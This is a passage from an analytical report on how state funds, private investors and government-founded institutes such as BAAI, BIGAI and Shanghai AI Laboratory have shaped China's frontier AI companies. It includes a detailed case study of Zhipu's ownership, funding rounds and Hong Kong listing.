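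Many of the funds also failed to attract private partners. By early 2020, they had raised 4.76 trillion yuan against a target of 11 trillion. At four provincial funds in Shandong, the government and provincial state companies had supplied about 81% of the capital. Luong and colleagues also cite a 2014 Chinese study which found that guidance funds drove private capital out of places with mature venture markets.

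Location may explain much of the conflict in the evidence. Beraja and colleagues found hardly any private funds in many poorer provinces, while government funds were spread across the country. A distant investor could learn a lot from a state investment in a little-known company in one of those provinces. But most of the frontier labs are in Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou, where a promising founder can easily meet private investors.

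### The record of the frontier labs

None of the five leading start-ups that WireScreen studied began as a state-owned company. According to its records, state capital arrived later, through funds and partnerships. Shanghai state investors joined StepFun's round in January 2026, almost three years after the company began. Moonshot raised $700 million that month at a $10 billion valuation. In May it added more state-backed shareholders, including the Beijing AI Industry Investment Fund and a fund under Shanghai Guosheng Group, Cheng reported in China Daily. DeepSeek's founder paid for the lab himself before any state fund bought shares.

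*China is turning away from a private-led system*, an opinion article in Science|Business, makes the same argument about DeepSeek and five other well-known technology companies from Hangzhou. All six benefited from China's innovation policies, but none emerged through guidance funds or state purchasing.

One of those five, the robot maker Unitree, shows how the state can lead at a later stage. Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* describes it as a little-known company for several years after its founding in 2016. In November 2023 the industry ministry named humanoid robots as a potentially disruptive technology. Unitree soon raised nearly 1 billion yuan from two state-backed investors and private ones such as the delivery company Meituan. The government first signalled its interest in the whole industry, and public and private investors then funded the company together.

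### Pragmatik Labs

Private firms led the first funding round of Lin Junyang's start-up, with a state fund in a supporting role. Lin left Alibaba on 4 March 2026 and registered a company in Shanghai on 13 May. In June The Information reported that the round was complete, at a post-money valuation of $2 billion, according to 凤凰网's *林俊旸官宣AI创企语用科技！腾讯投了，做Agent* (2026). On 12 August Lin named Gaorong Ventures and HongShan as the joint lead investors, and Tencent and the city-financed Shanghai Future Industries Fund as supporting investors.

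The reported sums suggest that the Shanghai fund invested little in Lin Junyang's AI company. Gaorong and HongShan each invested $100 million and Tencent $20 million, according to press reports relayed in 每日经济新闻's *前阿里千问技术负责人林俊旸创办AI公司，估值20亿美元，腾讯跟投* (2026). These three investments account for the entire reported total of $220 million. Company records put outside investors' combined share at 12%, worth $240 million at the reported $2 billion valuation. The extra $20 million could be the Shanghai fund's, but rounding or another small investor could also explain it.

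Pragmatik fits the second account. Private firms led the round and apparently supplied nearly all the money. They had little need for a government signal because Lin was already famous for running Qwen. Pragmatik had no model, product or demonstration in August, so the investors were paying for a reputation, as The Next Web observed. The order in which the investors joined is less certain than press reports suggest, because the city's fund may have been in the round from the beginning without any journalist noticing.

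Shanghai may have invested mainly to attract the company to the city. An article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, headlined "Shanghai snatched Lin Junyang", presented the fund's investment as part of the city's success in winning the company. A city can let private firms judge the founder and still use its money to influence where the company settles. Lin had registered in Shanghai before the first reports of the round, but he could already have been talking to the city by then.

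By November Pragmatik had raised new funding at a $5 billion valuation, according to a Bloomberg report cited in TechNode's *Ex-Qwen chief’s Pragmatik Labs raises funding at $5 billion valuation* (2026). Gaorong, HongShan and Tencent had all backed the company by August, so new investors had their example to follow as well as the state's. A data set that recorded only dates might miss this and show the new funding as private money following a state investment.

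### How foreign investors lost their place

Foreign investors used to play a larger role in this market, alongside state funds and private Chinese investors. Deals that included a foreign investor fell from 54.8% of the value of Chinese venture deals in 2018 to roughly 20% in 2023, according to Wang. These figures count the full value of each deal, so the foreign investors' own share of the money was smaller.

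President Biden signed an executive order in August 2023 that prohibits some US investments in Chinese AI, chip and quantum companies and requires investors to notify the US government of others. It took effect in January 2025.

In late April 2026, China's top economic planning body told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance not to accept American capital in funding rounds without explicit clearance, Lazarus (2026) reported in *DeepSeek and China’s AI boom are increasingly powered by state money*. Officials were reportedly reacting to Meta's $2 billion purchase in 2025 of Manus, a maker of AI agents, which had alarmed them.

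Most of the foreign retreat happened before either limit took effect. Dollar funds' share of the money raised for Chinese venture capital fell from nearly 14% in 2021 to barely 1% by early 2025. Wang attributes part of this decline to the American order, because many international firms split off their Chinese businesses or left before it came into force. China's 2021 crackdown on its technology companies also hurt investment, and a US law that could remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges made it harder for investors to sell their shares.

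### Who replaced the foreign money

Chinese AI companies raised $23.3 billion in 2021 but only $10 billion to $11 billion a year in 2024 and 2025, according to PitchBook data cited by Lazarus. Funding recovered in 2026, when the companies raised more in six months than in all of 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Draws More Funding in Six Months Than All of 2025*.

State investors became more visible. PitchBook counted fewer than 10 AI deals a year with government-linked investors before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025. These counts must leave out many deals, since Beraja and colleagues traced more than 20,000 government investments in AI firms between 2000 and 2023, though they used a much broader definition of AI and included indirect purchases.

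Joy Chen of Renmin University and two co-authors found that state funds can replace private investors who pull out. Their study of the US–China trade war, described in Renmin University of China's *RUC School of Economics lecturer publishes collaborative paper in JDE* (2025), shows that private venture firms cut their investments in the affected industries while government funds kept investing. Start-ups in those industries also became more likely to get further money from government funds, especially if they were innovative. In that case, the state followed private investors into companies and kept investing after some of those investors had stopped.

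At the frontier labs, however, Tencent, Alibaba and domestic venture firms gained more from the foreign retreat than state funds did. Tencent owns shares in all five start-ups that WireScreen examined, and Alibaba is the largest outside shareholder of MiniMax, with 12.6%. HongShan, a venture firm, owns shares in four of the five. It was the Chinese arm of Sequoia, an American firm, until the two separated in 2023, so some of the change from foreign to domestic investors involved the same people under a new name.

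Moonshot is a possible exception, because its new state-backed shareholders became publicly known within a month of the Chinese instruction on American capital. But a funding round that large takes time to arrange, so the company may have been talking to them before the instruction.

The state gained more ground among the investors who supply money to venture funds. Wang reports that state-owned capital made up 82% of new contributions from such investors in 2024. KrASIA's *Beneath the bureaucracy* quotes a lower figure from a partner at the investment bank Lighthouse Capital, who said the state's share of the money in yuan funds rose from 20% in 2014 to 41% in 2023. The two figures cover different years and may define state capital differently. On either figure, a private firm that leads a funding round may be investing a good deal of public money. If Gaorong or HongShan bought its Pragmatik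 shares through a yuan fund, some of that money may have come from the state.

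## What do state-founded AI institutes do, and where do their researchers go?

Governments created China's main AI research institutes and funded them from the start, whereas most of the frontier labs took state money late. Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen each set up a large institute between 2018 and 2020, before most of today's leading start-ups existed. Those start-ups later hired some of the institutes' research teams or grew out of them.

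### Why governments built institutes

A guidance fund eventually has to sell its shares, so it needs companies that can make money, and basic research rarely does. Universities do basic research, but a single group on ordinary grants usually can't afford a large computing cluster and the engineers to run it.

ChinAI's *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019*, a newsletter report by an anonymous attendee, describes local governments working hard to carry out the 2017 national AI strategy. They wanted to fix a shortage of top researchers and fundamental breakthroughs. BAAI planned to choose 300 scholars over three years and pay each of them more than 500,000 yuan a year, according to Xinhua's *Beijing to support 100 AI talents each year* (2019). Paying all 300 at once would have cost more than 150 million yuan a year. BAAI's dean thought even the youngest scholar was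 too old, because Turing and Gödel had done groundbreaking work at 24.

The institutes are what Chinese officials call "new-type research and development institutions", independent bodies that can usually hire and pay more flexibly than a university. The Shanghai Science and Technology Commission gives long-term funding to those that take on strategic tasks. It has registered 36 of them across all fields and reviews their performance, so the funding lasts longer than a normal grant but still has conditions.

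State institutes also let the government back ideas that investors would not. A start-up that has to raise money every year can hardly spend a decade on an unfashionable theory. CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* documents state support for several routes to general AI, including ones that do not rely on language models.

The table draws on the institutes' own descriptions, CSET's study of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), and *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 review of Chinese bodies that do work similar to that of the American and British AI safety institutes. Public accounts usually list the funders but not the amounts.

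| | BAAI | BIGAI | Shanghai AI Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | November 2018 | Late 2020 | July 2020 |
| Public sponsors | Beijing city; science ministry | Beijing city; science ministry | Shanghai city; possibly central government |
| Budget | Total unknown; stipends above 500,000 yuan per scholar | Unknown | Unknown |
| Head | Wang Zhongyuan (as of 2024) | Zhu Songchun | Zhou Bowen, since April 2024 |
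| Staffing | About 100 employees in 2023, plus university researchers | Core of about 30 scientists educated at leading American and British universities | International recruits; some overlap with the AI company SenseTime |
| Main results | Wu Dao models; open-source tools | Tong Test; robot research; part in a "social simulator" | OpenCompass model rankings; AI tools for science |

### Wu Dao

BAAI was well placed to combine the work of rival universities. Its *About Us* page lists universities, research institutes and leading AI companies among its founding members. In March 2021 it announced Wu Dao ("enlightenment") 1.0, which Synced (2021) called China's first home-grown model system of its scale. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor and BAAI's academic vice-president, led more than 100 scientists from Tsinghua, Peking University and other institutions on the project.

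The team measured its work against GPT-3, OpenAI's language model with 175 billion parameters, which produced fluent text but did poorly at complex reasoning. BAAI wanted to develop large Chinese models and study general intelligence at a more basic level.

Wu Dao 2.0 followed three months later with 1.75 trillion parameters. That was ten times as many as GPT-3 and 150 billion more than Google's largest model of the kind, according to Engadget's *China's gigantic multi-modal AI is no one-trick pony*. The model could hold a conversation, write poems and interpret pictures. In the South China Morning Post, Feng called it the most sophisticated language model in the world.

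Wu Dao 2.0's parameter count is a poor guide to its ability, and made it look further ahead than it was. BAAI's researchers trained it with an open-source system similar to Google's "mixture of experts", in which a model contains many sub-networks and sends each piece of text through only a few of them. GPT-3 uses all its parameters every time. So although Wu Dao 2.0 had about ten times as many parameters as GPT-3, it probably needed much less than ten times the computation per word.

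The project still mattered because of its timing. DeepSeek, Moonshot and StepFun did not start until 2023. In 2021, BAAI was one of the few places outside the big technology firms where a Chinese researcher could work on a model this large. Companies had some part in the project too. Analytics India Magazine's *Wu Dao 2.0* lists the phone maker Xiaomi, the video platform Kuaishou and the delivery company Meituan alongside the scientists.

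By June 2024 several Wu Dao researchers were running prominent start-ups, as Jiang (2024) reported in *Beijing non-profit academy offers open-source AI tools to fuel country's adoption*. Tang himself is a founder of Zhipu.

BAAI had meanwhile stopped trying to build the largest model. Wu Dao 3.0, released in July 2023, was a family of compact models that start-ups could afford to run. In *Wu Dao 3.0*, Dilmegani attributes the change to American restrictions on advanced chips. The start-ups may also have contributed, since they could now raise private money for large models and hire the people who knew how to train them. In 2024 BAAI released open-source models and tools to spread the technology within China.

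BAAI's openness was also its main defence when the United States put it on the Entity List in March 2025. BAAI said in a statement that its research was publicly accessible and that it took part in international dialogues on AI safety (Cheng, 2025, *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*).

### Zhu Songchun and BIGAI

BIGAI began with the recruitment of Zhu Songchun, who earned his doctorate at Harvard in 1996 and became a leading computer-vision researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). American defence agencies paid for much of his work there. CSET cites a Newsweek report that put his US government funding at $30 million.

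In September 2020 Zhu joined Peking University to lead its Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The university was already working with Beijing city and the central government to set up a separate research institute, and Zhu was to help, according to Peking University's *Artificial intelligence expert Zhu Songchun return to China from US* (2020). That institute became BIGAI. Zhu told senior state bodies that its work was as important as "two bombs, one satellite", the programme that gave China nuclear weapons, missiles and its first satellite. He also sits on the national political advisory body, which gives him a direct way to put his case to officials.

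Zhu thinks most of the industry has misunderstood intelligence. In a profile on BIGAI's website, he argues that today's popular models "are not truly intelligent" because they depend on huge amounts of data and computing power. This is partly a criticism of his own early work, in which he pioneered data-driven statistical methods and built what BIGAI describes as the first large annotated image collection.

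His alternative is "small data, big tasks". A language model learns from vast amounts of text by predicting the next word. Zhu wants an AI that learns from a few examples because it already has some understanding of the physical world and of what people want. In an interview with Yuan (2025), in *Song-Chun Zhu*, he set three conditions for general AI:

- It can complete an unlimited range of tasks, not just a list that its makers have defined.
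- It works out for itself what needs doing in a situation.
- Its own values drive its decisions, where a conventional model passively follows its data.

For example, a household robot that met these conditions would see water on the floor and mop it up before anyone slipped, without needing instructions or training on thousands of spills.

BIGAI has developed the Tong Test to measure progress toward AGI. It is based partly on assessments of infant development and scores both abilities and values. According to BIGAI, a team under Zhu also built a system that lets robots infer a human partner's values during a shared task and adjust as the two communicate.

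Zhu told Yuan that American companies benefit when other countries believe they can't overcome barriers in data, computing power and chips. He also complained that China's "battle of a hundred models" in 2023 had produced imitations and wasted money. DeepSeek's rise later that month supports part of his argument, because its model came close to the best American ones with less computing power. But DeepSeek built a large language model, the approach Zhu wants China to move beyond.

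Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* presents BIGAI as a flagship of a top-priority state project. BIGAI is evidence for that view, since CSET's *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* describes it as the only Chinese lab that openly makes AGI its sole mission. But the national plans give AGI far less attention. The Chinese term in BIGAI's name can also mean either AGI or "general-purpose AI". A translator's note to Yuan's article says that Chinese writers usually mean the second, though BIGAI itself uses "AGI" in English.

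### CSET's study of Wuhan

Zhu's ideas have also reached Wuhan, where two groups from Beijing run separate projects in the same high-tech zone. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and Huawei announced a "general AI platform" with the zone in May 2021. Peking University opened its Wuhan institute in November 2022, with Zhu as chief scientist and Wu Zhiqiang, a former professor at Wright State University in Ohio, as executive director.

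CSET documents the first project fairly well from local government notices and Chinese news reports. A computing centre opened in May 2021 and had quadrupled its capacity by September 2024. It hosts Zidong Taichu, a model for text, images and other data that the Institute of Automation and Huawei developed with a local research institute. The centre had reportedly served 300 companies and helped develop more than 200 applications.

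The Peking University group is building the social simulator, which had reached version 1.0 by October 2024. Chen Shuo, who runs a laboratory at BIGAI, described it as a virtual society of millions of people, each with values that affect how they act. Officials could test a policy in the simulation and study its long-term effects before using it in the real city. Zhu said the simulator would combine data from individuals, groups and public services, give early warnings and monitor population flows.

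CSET's larger claims are inferences. It concludes that BIGAI and Zhu "almost certainly" inspired the change from an industrial project to a plan for governing the whole city. It also expects a national roll-out if Wuhan succeeds, because Chinese technology programmes often begin with a local trial and Wuhan has hosted at least two others. CSET suspects that the system will help control public opinion, because research at Tsinghua on a similar simulator has included how inflammatory messages spread. Zhu plays down any link to existing urban surveillance systems.

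CSET's evidence is weakest on whether the AI is learning from the city. The project's leaders say they want it to, and CSET treats this as a possible route to AGI. But companies can rent a computing centre without teaching a central AI anything, and the published descriptions mostly present the simulator as a planning tool. CSET cites a 2025 guide from China's main science-funding agency as confirmation of state backing for the simulator, but the passage it quotes calls for research on realistic simulations in general and does not mention Wuhan.

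### Shanghai AI Laboratory

Shanghai's institute has closer ties to industry. The acting mayor unveiled it in July 2020 at a ceremony where companies and funds signed deals worth more than 30 billion yuan (He, 2020, *Shanghai launches dedicated AI lab at WAIC*). The institute aims to produce original theories and support China's AI industry.

The laboratory's most widely used product is probably OpenCompass, a platform that runs Chinese and foreign models through standard tests and ranks them. On the software site GitHub, OpenCompass has more than ten times as many stars, a rough measure of popularity among users, as BAAI's equivalent. Any company can use OpenCompass to compare its model with competitors' without building its own tests. The laboratory also researches AI risks and has published a framework for managing them.

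In 2026 the laboratory opened its computing power, data and models to outside partners in scientific research, according to the article Fudan University translated as *Advancing AI as a “Nascent Industry”* (2026). In one project it worked with an energy-storage company and China University of Petroleum on new battery materials, and the results are in use at a power station. The laboratory has also processed more than 25 million scientific papers into a database that AI systems can search.

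### Movement in both directions

The best-known people to leave the institutes for start-ups worked on large models. They include Tang, the other Wu Dao researchers, and Luo Gen, who went from Shanghai AI Laboratory to Dai Jifeng's company, Naive AI.

Others moved from companies to the institutes, often to lead them. Tang Xiao'ou, who had founded SenseTime, was Shanghai AI Laboratory's first director and led it until his death in late 2023. Zhou Bowen, who succeeded him in April 2024, had spent 14 years at IBM and four at the online retailer JD.com before founding the start-up Frontis.ai in December 2021.

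"Movement" can be misleading, because many of these people keep one post when they take another. Tsinghua University's *Bowen Zhou* profile calls him a professor and lists both the laboratory and Frontis.ai as current, although someone may keep the title of founder without working for the company. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* found at least two researchers, Conghui He and Yu Liu, with links to both SenseTime and the Shanghai laboratory, and did not try to count the rest. These arrangements help ideas travel quickly between public and private research, but they also make it hard to tell who paid for a particular result.

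### Own research or a service to companies?

BIGAI mainly pursues its own programme, whose direction Zhu chose. Chatbot companies have little immediate use for a test based on infant development. If Zhu is right to reject the language-model approach, BIGAI could turn out to be the most valuable of the institutes, but so far the leading start-ups have invested in that approach.

BAAI led Chinese work on large models in 2021, but since then it has increasingly supplied tools for others to use. Shanghai AI Laboratory does substantial research of its own and maintains tests, data and computing systems that many outsiders use. Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen is more of a service provider. It supplied the computing power for PanGu-α and ERNIE 3.0 Titan, two of China's most advanced models in 2021, which Huawei and Baidu helped develop.

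For the companies trying to build AGI, the institutes have therefore mattered more as a source of people and shared resources than for their own models. Governments did not necessarily plan this. BAAI aimed to make breakthroughs as well as train researchers, and it probably did not intend to lose so many of its model builders to start-ups. It did not train them from scratch, since Tang was already a Tsinghua professor, but it gave them the chance to work on a very large model before private investors were willing to pay for one.

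Governments now sometimes plan for start-ups when they set up an institute. Shanghai and the education ministry support the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a separate body where students and teachers run research projects that can become companies. It has produced 24 companies with a combined valuation of more than 3 billion yuan. Their average valuation, about 125 million yuan, is roughly 1% of Naive AI's reported valuation.

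## How did a Tsinghua laboratory become Zhipu, a listed company with state shareholders?

Zhipu went from a university laboratory to the Hong Kong stock exchange in six and a half years. Private investors funded most of the first five years. Funds run or mostly financed by local governments then provided 82% of the money in its last private round, but the founders still hold by far the largest block of votes.

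### The laboratory

Tang Jie, who comes from a remote part of Sichuan, earned his doctorate at Tsinghua and stayed there to teach. His field was data mining, the search for patterns in large data sets. He worked with Li Juanzi, another Tsinghua professor, in a group best known for AMiner, an online database of researchers and their papers.

The Wall Street Journal profiled Tang and his former student Yang Zhilin in August 2026, in an article republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima. Members of Tang's lab sometimes worked until 3 a.m. to finish an experiment. Kevin Zhong, who worked there briefly during his master's degree, said the group published constantly in top journals and knew "perfectly how to monetize their work". After his doctorate, Yang returned to China to help with Tang's research while planning Moonshot.

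### The spin-off and its intellectual property

In 2018 the central government made it easier for university researchers to start companies, and Tang founded Zhipu the next year. According to To Vima, he funded it partly with a data-analytics platform he ran, whose clients included Google and IBM. The description fits AMiner.

The fullest account of Zhipu's ownership is its listing prospectus of 30 December 2025. The GitHub user saranormous has posted an unofficial, machine-made English copy. The copy has gaps and mistakes, but its count of the founders' shares exactly matches the one in *Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate* (2026), a stock exchange filing under Zhipu's legal name, Knowledge Atlas Technology.

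Zhipu registered on 11 June 2019 with 10 million yuan of capital. Its largest shareholder, with 49.38%, was Beijing Lianpai, a partnership that Liu Debing managed and almost wholly owned. Tang held 21.97% in his own name and Li Juanzi held 4%. Two outside investors, Huakong Technology Transfer and CAS Star, held 11.99% and 10.67%. Liu and two other founders held the remaining 2% in their own names. Tsinghua itself was not a founding shareholder.

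The prospectus describes one exchange of intellectual property for shares, which took place after Zhipu was founded. A company called Innovation Zhiyuan gave Zhipu rights appraised at 20.37 million yuan as of March 2021 and received 5% of Zhipu in return. "Zhiyuan" is also the Chinese name of BAAI, the Beijing state institute where Tang was then leading the Wu Dao project. The shared name and the date suggest that the rights may have come from BAAI, but they do not prove it.

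Whoever owned Innovation Zhiyuan profited from the exchange. In August 2025 Innovation Zhiyuan sold just under a third of its original shares for 80 million yuan, about four times the appraised value of all the rights it had given up, and still held some shares afterward.

Zhipu later bought another company with Tsinghua links. In September 2023 it agreed to pay 73 million yuan in cash for the 95% of Beijing Lingxin Intelligent that it did not already own. The sellers included Tsinghua professor Huang Minlie and a shareholder that appears in the saranormous copy as "Tsinghua Technology".

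### Models and private investors

Zhipu began work on GLM, short for General Language Model, in 2020. OpenAI released GPT-3 that year, and Tang wanted to match it. The first large version, GLM-10B, came out in 2021 and had 10 billion parameters. Zhipu released the much larger GLM-130B openly in 2022, and the chatbot model ChatGLM in March 2023.

The company attributes most of the rises in its valuation to these models. Investors valued it at 700 million yuan before its Series A round, 1.9 billion before the next round, which followed GLM-10B, and 3.85 billion after ChatGLM. The main new investors in 2023 were private: the venture firms Legend Capital and Qiming, the delivery company Meituan, which invested 300 million yuan, and the payments company Ant Group. Tencent added 200 million in August 2024.

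Zhipu already had some public money, but other people managed most of it. The city of Kunshan supplied 30% of one of Qiming's two funds. The national pension reserve, which also has an indirect stake in Moonshot, owned nearly all of a Legend Capital fund that put 95 million yuan into Zhipu in August 2024. One early investor, the venture firm Fortune Capital, had a Hunan provincial agency as an owner, but outside partners supplied about 96% of the money in its main Zhipu fund.

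### The cities arrive

Local governments began investing on a large scale in November 2024. The table lists the eight main funds and the date each funding round closed. The saranormous copy omits investors' names for part of the May 2025 round, so the amounts for Zhuhai, Hangzhou, Chengdu and Beijing's second payment come from matching share counts with the ownership table.

| Round closed | Fund | Public body behind it | Million yuan | Stake after listing |
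|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024, May 2025 | Beijing AI Industry Investment Fund | Beijing city | 200 + 200 | 1.81% |
| December 2024 | Zhongguancun Science City | Haidian District, Beijing | 500 | 1.88% |
| December 2024 | Daxing Industrial Fund | Daxing District, Beijing | 300 | 1.13% |
| December 2024 | Haihe Fuxin Youda Fund | Wuqing District, Tianjin (66% of the fund) | 950 | 3.57% |
| May 2025 | Zhuhai Huafa | Zhuhai city | 500 | 1.88% |
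| May 2025 | Zhihui Linghang | Pudong New District, Shanghai (99.8% of the fund) | 500 | 1.88% |
| May 2025 | Hangzhou Chengtou Industrial Fund | Hangzhou city | 350 | 1.31% |
| May 2025 | High-tech Orinno | Chengdu High-tech Zone | 300 | 1.13% |

The eight funds invested 3.8 billion yuan, 45% of the 8.36 billion that Zhipu raised before its listing. They put 3.6 billion of their money into the final round, Series B6, which raised 4.38 billion in all.

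The order of investment supports the view that state funds follow private investors into the frontier labs. Zhipu's shares cost about 60.5 yuan each in the final round, more than four times what Legend Capital and Qiming had paid in February 2023 (after adjusting for later share splits). The cities invested late, but their money was still important because everyone else together put only 777 million yuan into the final round. Private investors might have offered more if the cities had stayed out, though perhaps not at that price.

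Other public investors are harder to identify. The ownership table has no entry for Chongchuan, a district of the city of Nantong, but *Baoyue Lake FoF celebrates IPO milestone* (Nantong Municipal People's Government, 2026) describes Zhipu as the first company in a Chongchuan fund's portfolio to list. It is a fund of funds that works with outside managers, so it probably holds its interest through another shareholder.

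### Public customers

Central and local governments were also early customers of China's AI start-ups, To Vima reports, without giving amounts or naming contracts.

Zhipu's accounts offer only indirect evidence of whether a city that bought shares also bought software, because they break down revenue by product. In 2025, 74% of revenue came from installing models on customers' own computers, down from 84% a year earlier, according to Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*. Such sales suit government offices and state-owned companies that want to keep their data in-house, but they also suit private banks and manufacturers.

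Zhipu could not have funded its research from contracts, even generous ones. Its total revenue in 2024 was 312 million yuan, less than the city of Hangzhou invested in it the following May.

### The Entity List

On 16 January 2025 the US Commerce Department added Zhipu and nine of its subsidiaries to the Entity List, saying they were helping to modernise China's military through advanced AI research. Suppliers now need a US licence to send these companies anything that US export rules cover.

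Zhipu has more than 20 subsidiaries. In its prospectus, it argues that the licence requirement does not extend to those that are not on the list, citing the Commerce Department's published guidance. It also says it has applied export controls to the whole group as a precaution.

The dates suggest that the cities' investment was at most partly a rescue from American sanctions. Rounds worth 1.95 billion of their 3.8 billion yuan had closed before the Entity List decision. Zhuhai's money came soon after it. The city's fund agreed to lend Zhipu 100 million yuan on 26 January, ten days after the decision, and another 400 million on 17 March. Both loans were convertible notes, which became shares in May. Zhuhai may still have been negotiating before the decision.

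The effect on Zhipu's computing is hard to separate from that of the wider American limits on chip sales to China. Researchers at Zhipu told the Wall Street Journal that they often get a fifth of the high-end chips available to their peers at OpenAI and Google, but researchers at Alibaba said the same. Zhipu has put more work into running its models on Chinese chips. In its annual results, the company claims that the models now run about as efficiently on these chips as on leading foreign ones.

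The Entity List restricts exports but does not stop Americans from buying shares. Zhipu excluded US investors from its January 2026 listing, but the terms of its July share sale allowed large American institutions to take part.

### Who owns Zhipu and who votes

The listing reduced each existing shareholder's stake by about a twelfth. The table shows the main holdings just before and after the listing, according to the prospectus.

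| Shareholder | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' group | 33.03% | 30.22% |
| – Liu Debing and the partnerships he manages | 25.23% | 23.09% |
| – Tang Jie | 6.66% | 6.10% |
| – Three other founders, including Li Juanzi | 1.14% | 1.03% |
| Eight local-government-backed funds | 15.92% | 14.57% |
| Legend Capital's funds | 6.73% | 6.16% |
| Meituan | 4.27% | 3.91% |
| Ant Group | 3.99% | 3.65% |
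| Buyers of new shares | – | 8.50% |

The eight members of the founders' group agreed in April 2023 to vote together. Liu, the chairman, holds most of their votes. He manages Beijing Lianpai and two partnerships that hold employees' shares. The employees in them have a financial interest but no vote. Tang is the company's best-known founder, but he controls only about a fifth of the group's shares.

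Press accounts have given Tang and Liu equal prominence. In 2025, Chang and Li reported for the technology news service DIGITIMES that Zhipu had no single controlling shareholder and that the two men effectively controlled it. After further share issues, the group held 29.84% in July 2026, and the sale announced that month was to reduce its stake to 28.58%.

WireScreen, citing the prospectus, puts Tsinghua's stake at 3.5%. The copied ownership table does not list the university separately, but it indirectly supports that figure. After adding three investors that the table omits but whose purchases appear elsewhere in the prospectus, about 3.5% of the shares remain unaccounted for.

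WireScreen's other figure, 4.9% for government bodies, understates the state's stake. Six of the eight local funds have state managers and almost entirely public money, and they alone held 9.1% after the listing. The total rises to about 15.4%, not counting Tsinghua, if we add the public share of the Tianjin and Shanghai funds, the pension reserve, and the money from Kunshan and Xiamen in private firms' funds. WireScreen may have left out state-owned companies and guidance funds, as it did when it traced 18.1% of Moonshot to government bodies. Even if the two totals are not fully comparable, Moonshot's government ownership is probably not three times Zhipu's.

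The Saudi state is also an investor, through Prosperity7, a fund under the oil company Aramco. The fund bought shares for 213 million yuan in November 2024 and held 1.13% of Zhipu after the listing.

### Tang's two positions

Tang has more influence at Zhipu than his formal position suggests. The prospectus gives his title only as co-founder. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Clarification Announcement* (2026), dated 7 July, lists nine directors, including Li Juanzi as a non-executive director but not Tang.

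In practice he directs the company's main research. The Wall Street Journal reported that he was training its next flagship model and had written to staff in July about the value of pushing the technology's limits. Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* credits him with leading the company to its listing.

Tang remains a Tsinghua professor, and the university and the company still work closely together. Two days after the listing, they jointly held a conference on AGI in Beijing, where Tang gave a keynote as Zhipu's founder, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*. Geopolitechs reports that a Tsinghua laboratory initiated the conference. Yang Qiang, a professor on its round table, appears to be the Yang Qiang who is an independent director of Zhipu.

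### Losses and the listing

Zhipu needed large investors because it spends far more on research than it earns. In 2025 its revenue more than doubled to 724 million yuan, but it spent 3.18 billion on research and development, over four times as much. Its loss grew from 2.96 billion yuan in 2024 to 4.72 billion in 2025. The 2025 loss was 3.18 billion excluding certain accounting items.

In March 2025, Zhipu signed an agreement with the investment bank China International Capital Corporation to begin the supervised preparation that a mainland listing requires. It applied to list in Hong Kong at the end of June and listed there first, on 8 January 2026. Caixin reported an offer price of HK$116.20 a share and a valuation of HK$51.8 billion, or $6.7 billion, in *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025). The listing, including extra shares issued in February, raised HK$4.9 billion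 after costs. Zhipu had spent 94% of that by the end of June 2026.

On 9 July Zhipu announced that it would sell up to 19.78 million new shares at HK$1,588 each, more than 13 times the listing price. The sale would raise up to HK$31.4 billion for 4.25% of the company, more than six times what the listing had raised for a stake more than twice as large.

The price was also volatile. Later in July, Zhipu's shares fell almost 30% after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, Fortune (2026) reported.

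People familiar with Zhipu told the Wall Street Journal that its subscription revenue had reached a rate of $1 billion a year by July 2026, about twice DeepSeek's. That rate is roughly ten times Zhipu's total revenue in 2025. The company now calls itself Z.AI in public, though its July filings still use the name Knowledge Atlas Technology.

Zhipu still plans a second listing on the mainland, which shareholders approved on 22 June 2026. When news reports claimed in July that the company had withdrawn its preparatory filing, Zhipu called them inaccurate and said the preparation was complete.

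### What the public money bought

Public money allowed Zhipu to keep training large models until it could list its shares. The 3.6 billion yuan that the eight funds put into the last private round was slightly more than the company's research budget for 2025. Since the listing, the cities' money has become much less important. The July share sale was to bring in more than seven times as much as the eight funds had ever invested.

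The funds also got some temporary influence. Investors in the private rounds had common venture capital rights, such as demanding their money back or nominating a director. They also approved the group's annual budget, according to the prospectus. Public and private investors appear to have had these rights on similar terms. The special rights ended at or before the listing, and the prospectus reports no voting agreement among the outside investors. A city fund with under 2% of the votes can now do little alone against a founders' group with nearly 30%.

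Some governments may have obtained local investment as well. In October 2024 Zhipu set up a Tianjin subsidiary with a registered capital of 950 million yuan, and two months later the Tianjin fund closed an investment of the same amount. A Beijing subsidiary from September 2024 has a registered capital of 300 million yuan, which matches the investment by Daxing District's fund. The matching sums are consistent with the funds requiring Zhipu to spend their money locally, as many city funds do, but they do not prove it. Zhipu also has subsidiaries in Hangzhou, Zhuhai, Chengdu and Shanghai, where public funds invested, and in Nanjing and Shenzhen, whose governments are not among its main investors.

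The clearest return so far is a paper profit. At the closing price on 8 July 2026, the eight funds' shares were worth about HK$117 billion, roughly 28 times what they had paid. Chinese law bars all pre-listing shareholders from selling for a year after the listing, so the funds cannot take any of that profit before January 2027.

Even then they will not be able to sell all their shares in Hong Kong. About 64% of the shares the six state-managed funds held at the listing belonged to a class that does not trade there. A mainland listing could give those shares a market, so the cities have a direct financial interest in whether regulators approve it.

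## By what routes do professors found or join AI companies?

A Chinese professor can start an AI company and keep the university post, as Tang Jie did with Zhipu. Rules issued since 2015 entitle researchers to a large share of what their inventions earn and let them work for a company part-time or on leave. For the newest AI labs, the rules on working for a company probably matter more than those on inventions, because investors have been funding teams that had no product.

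### What inventors receive

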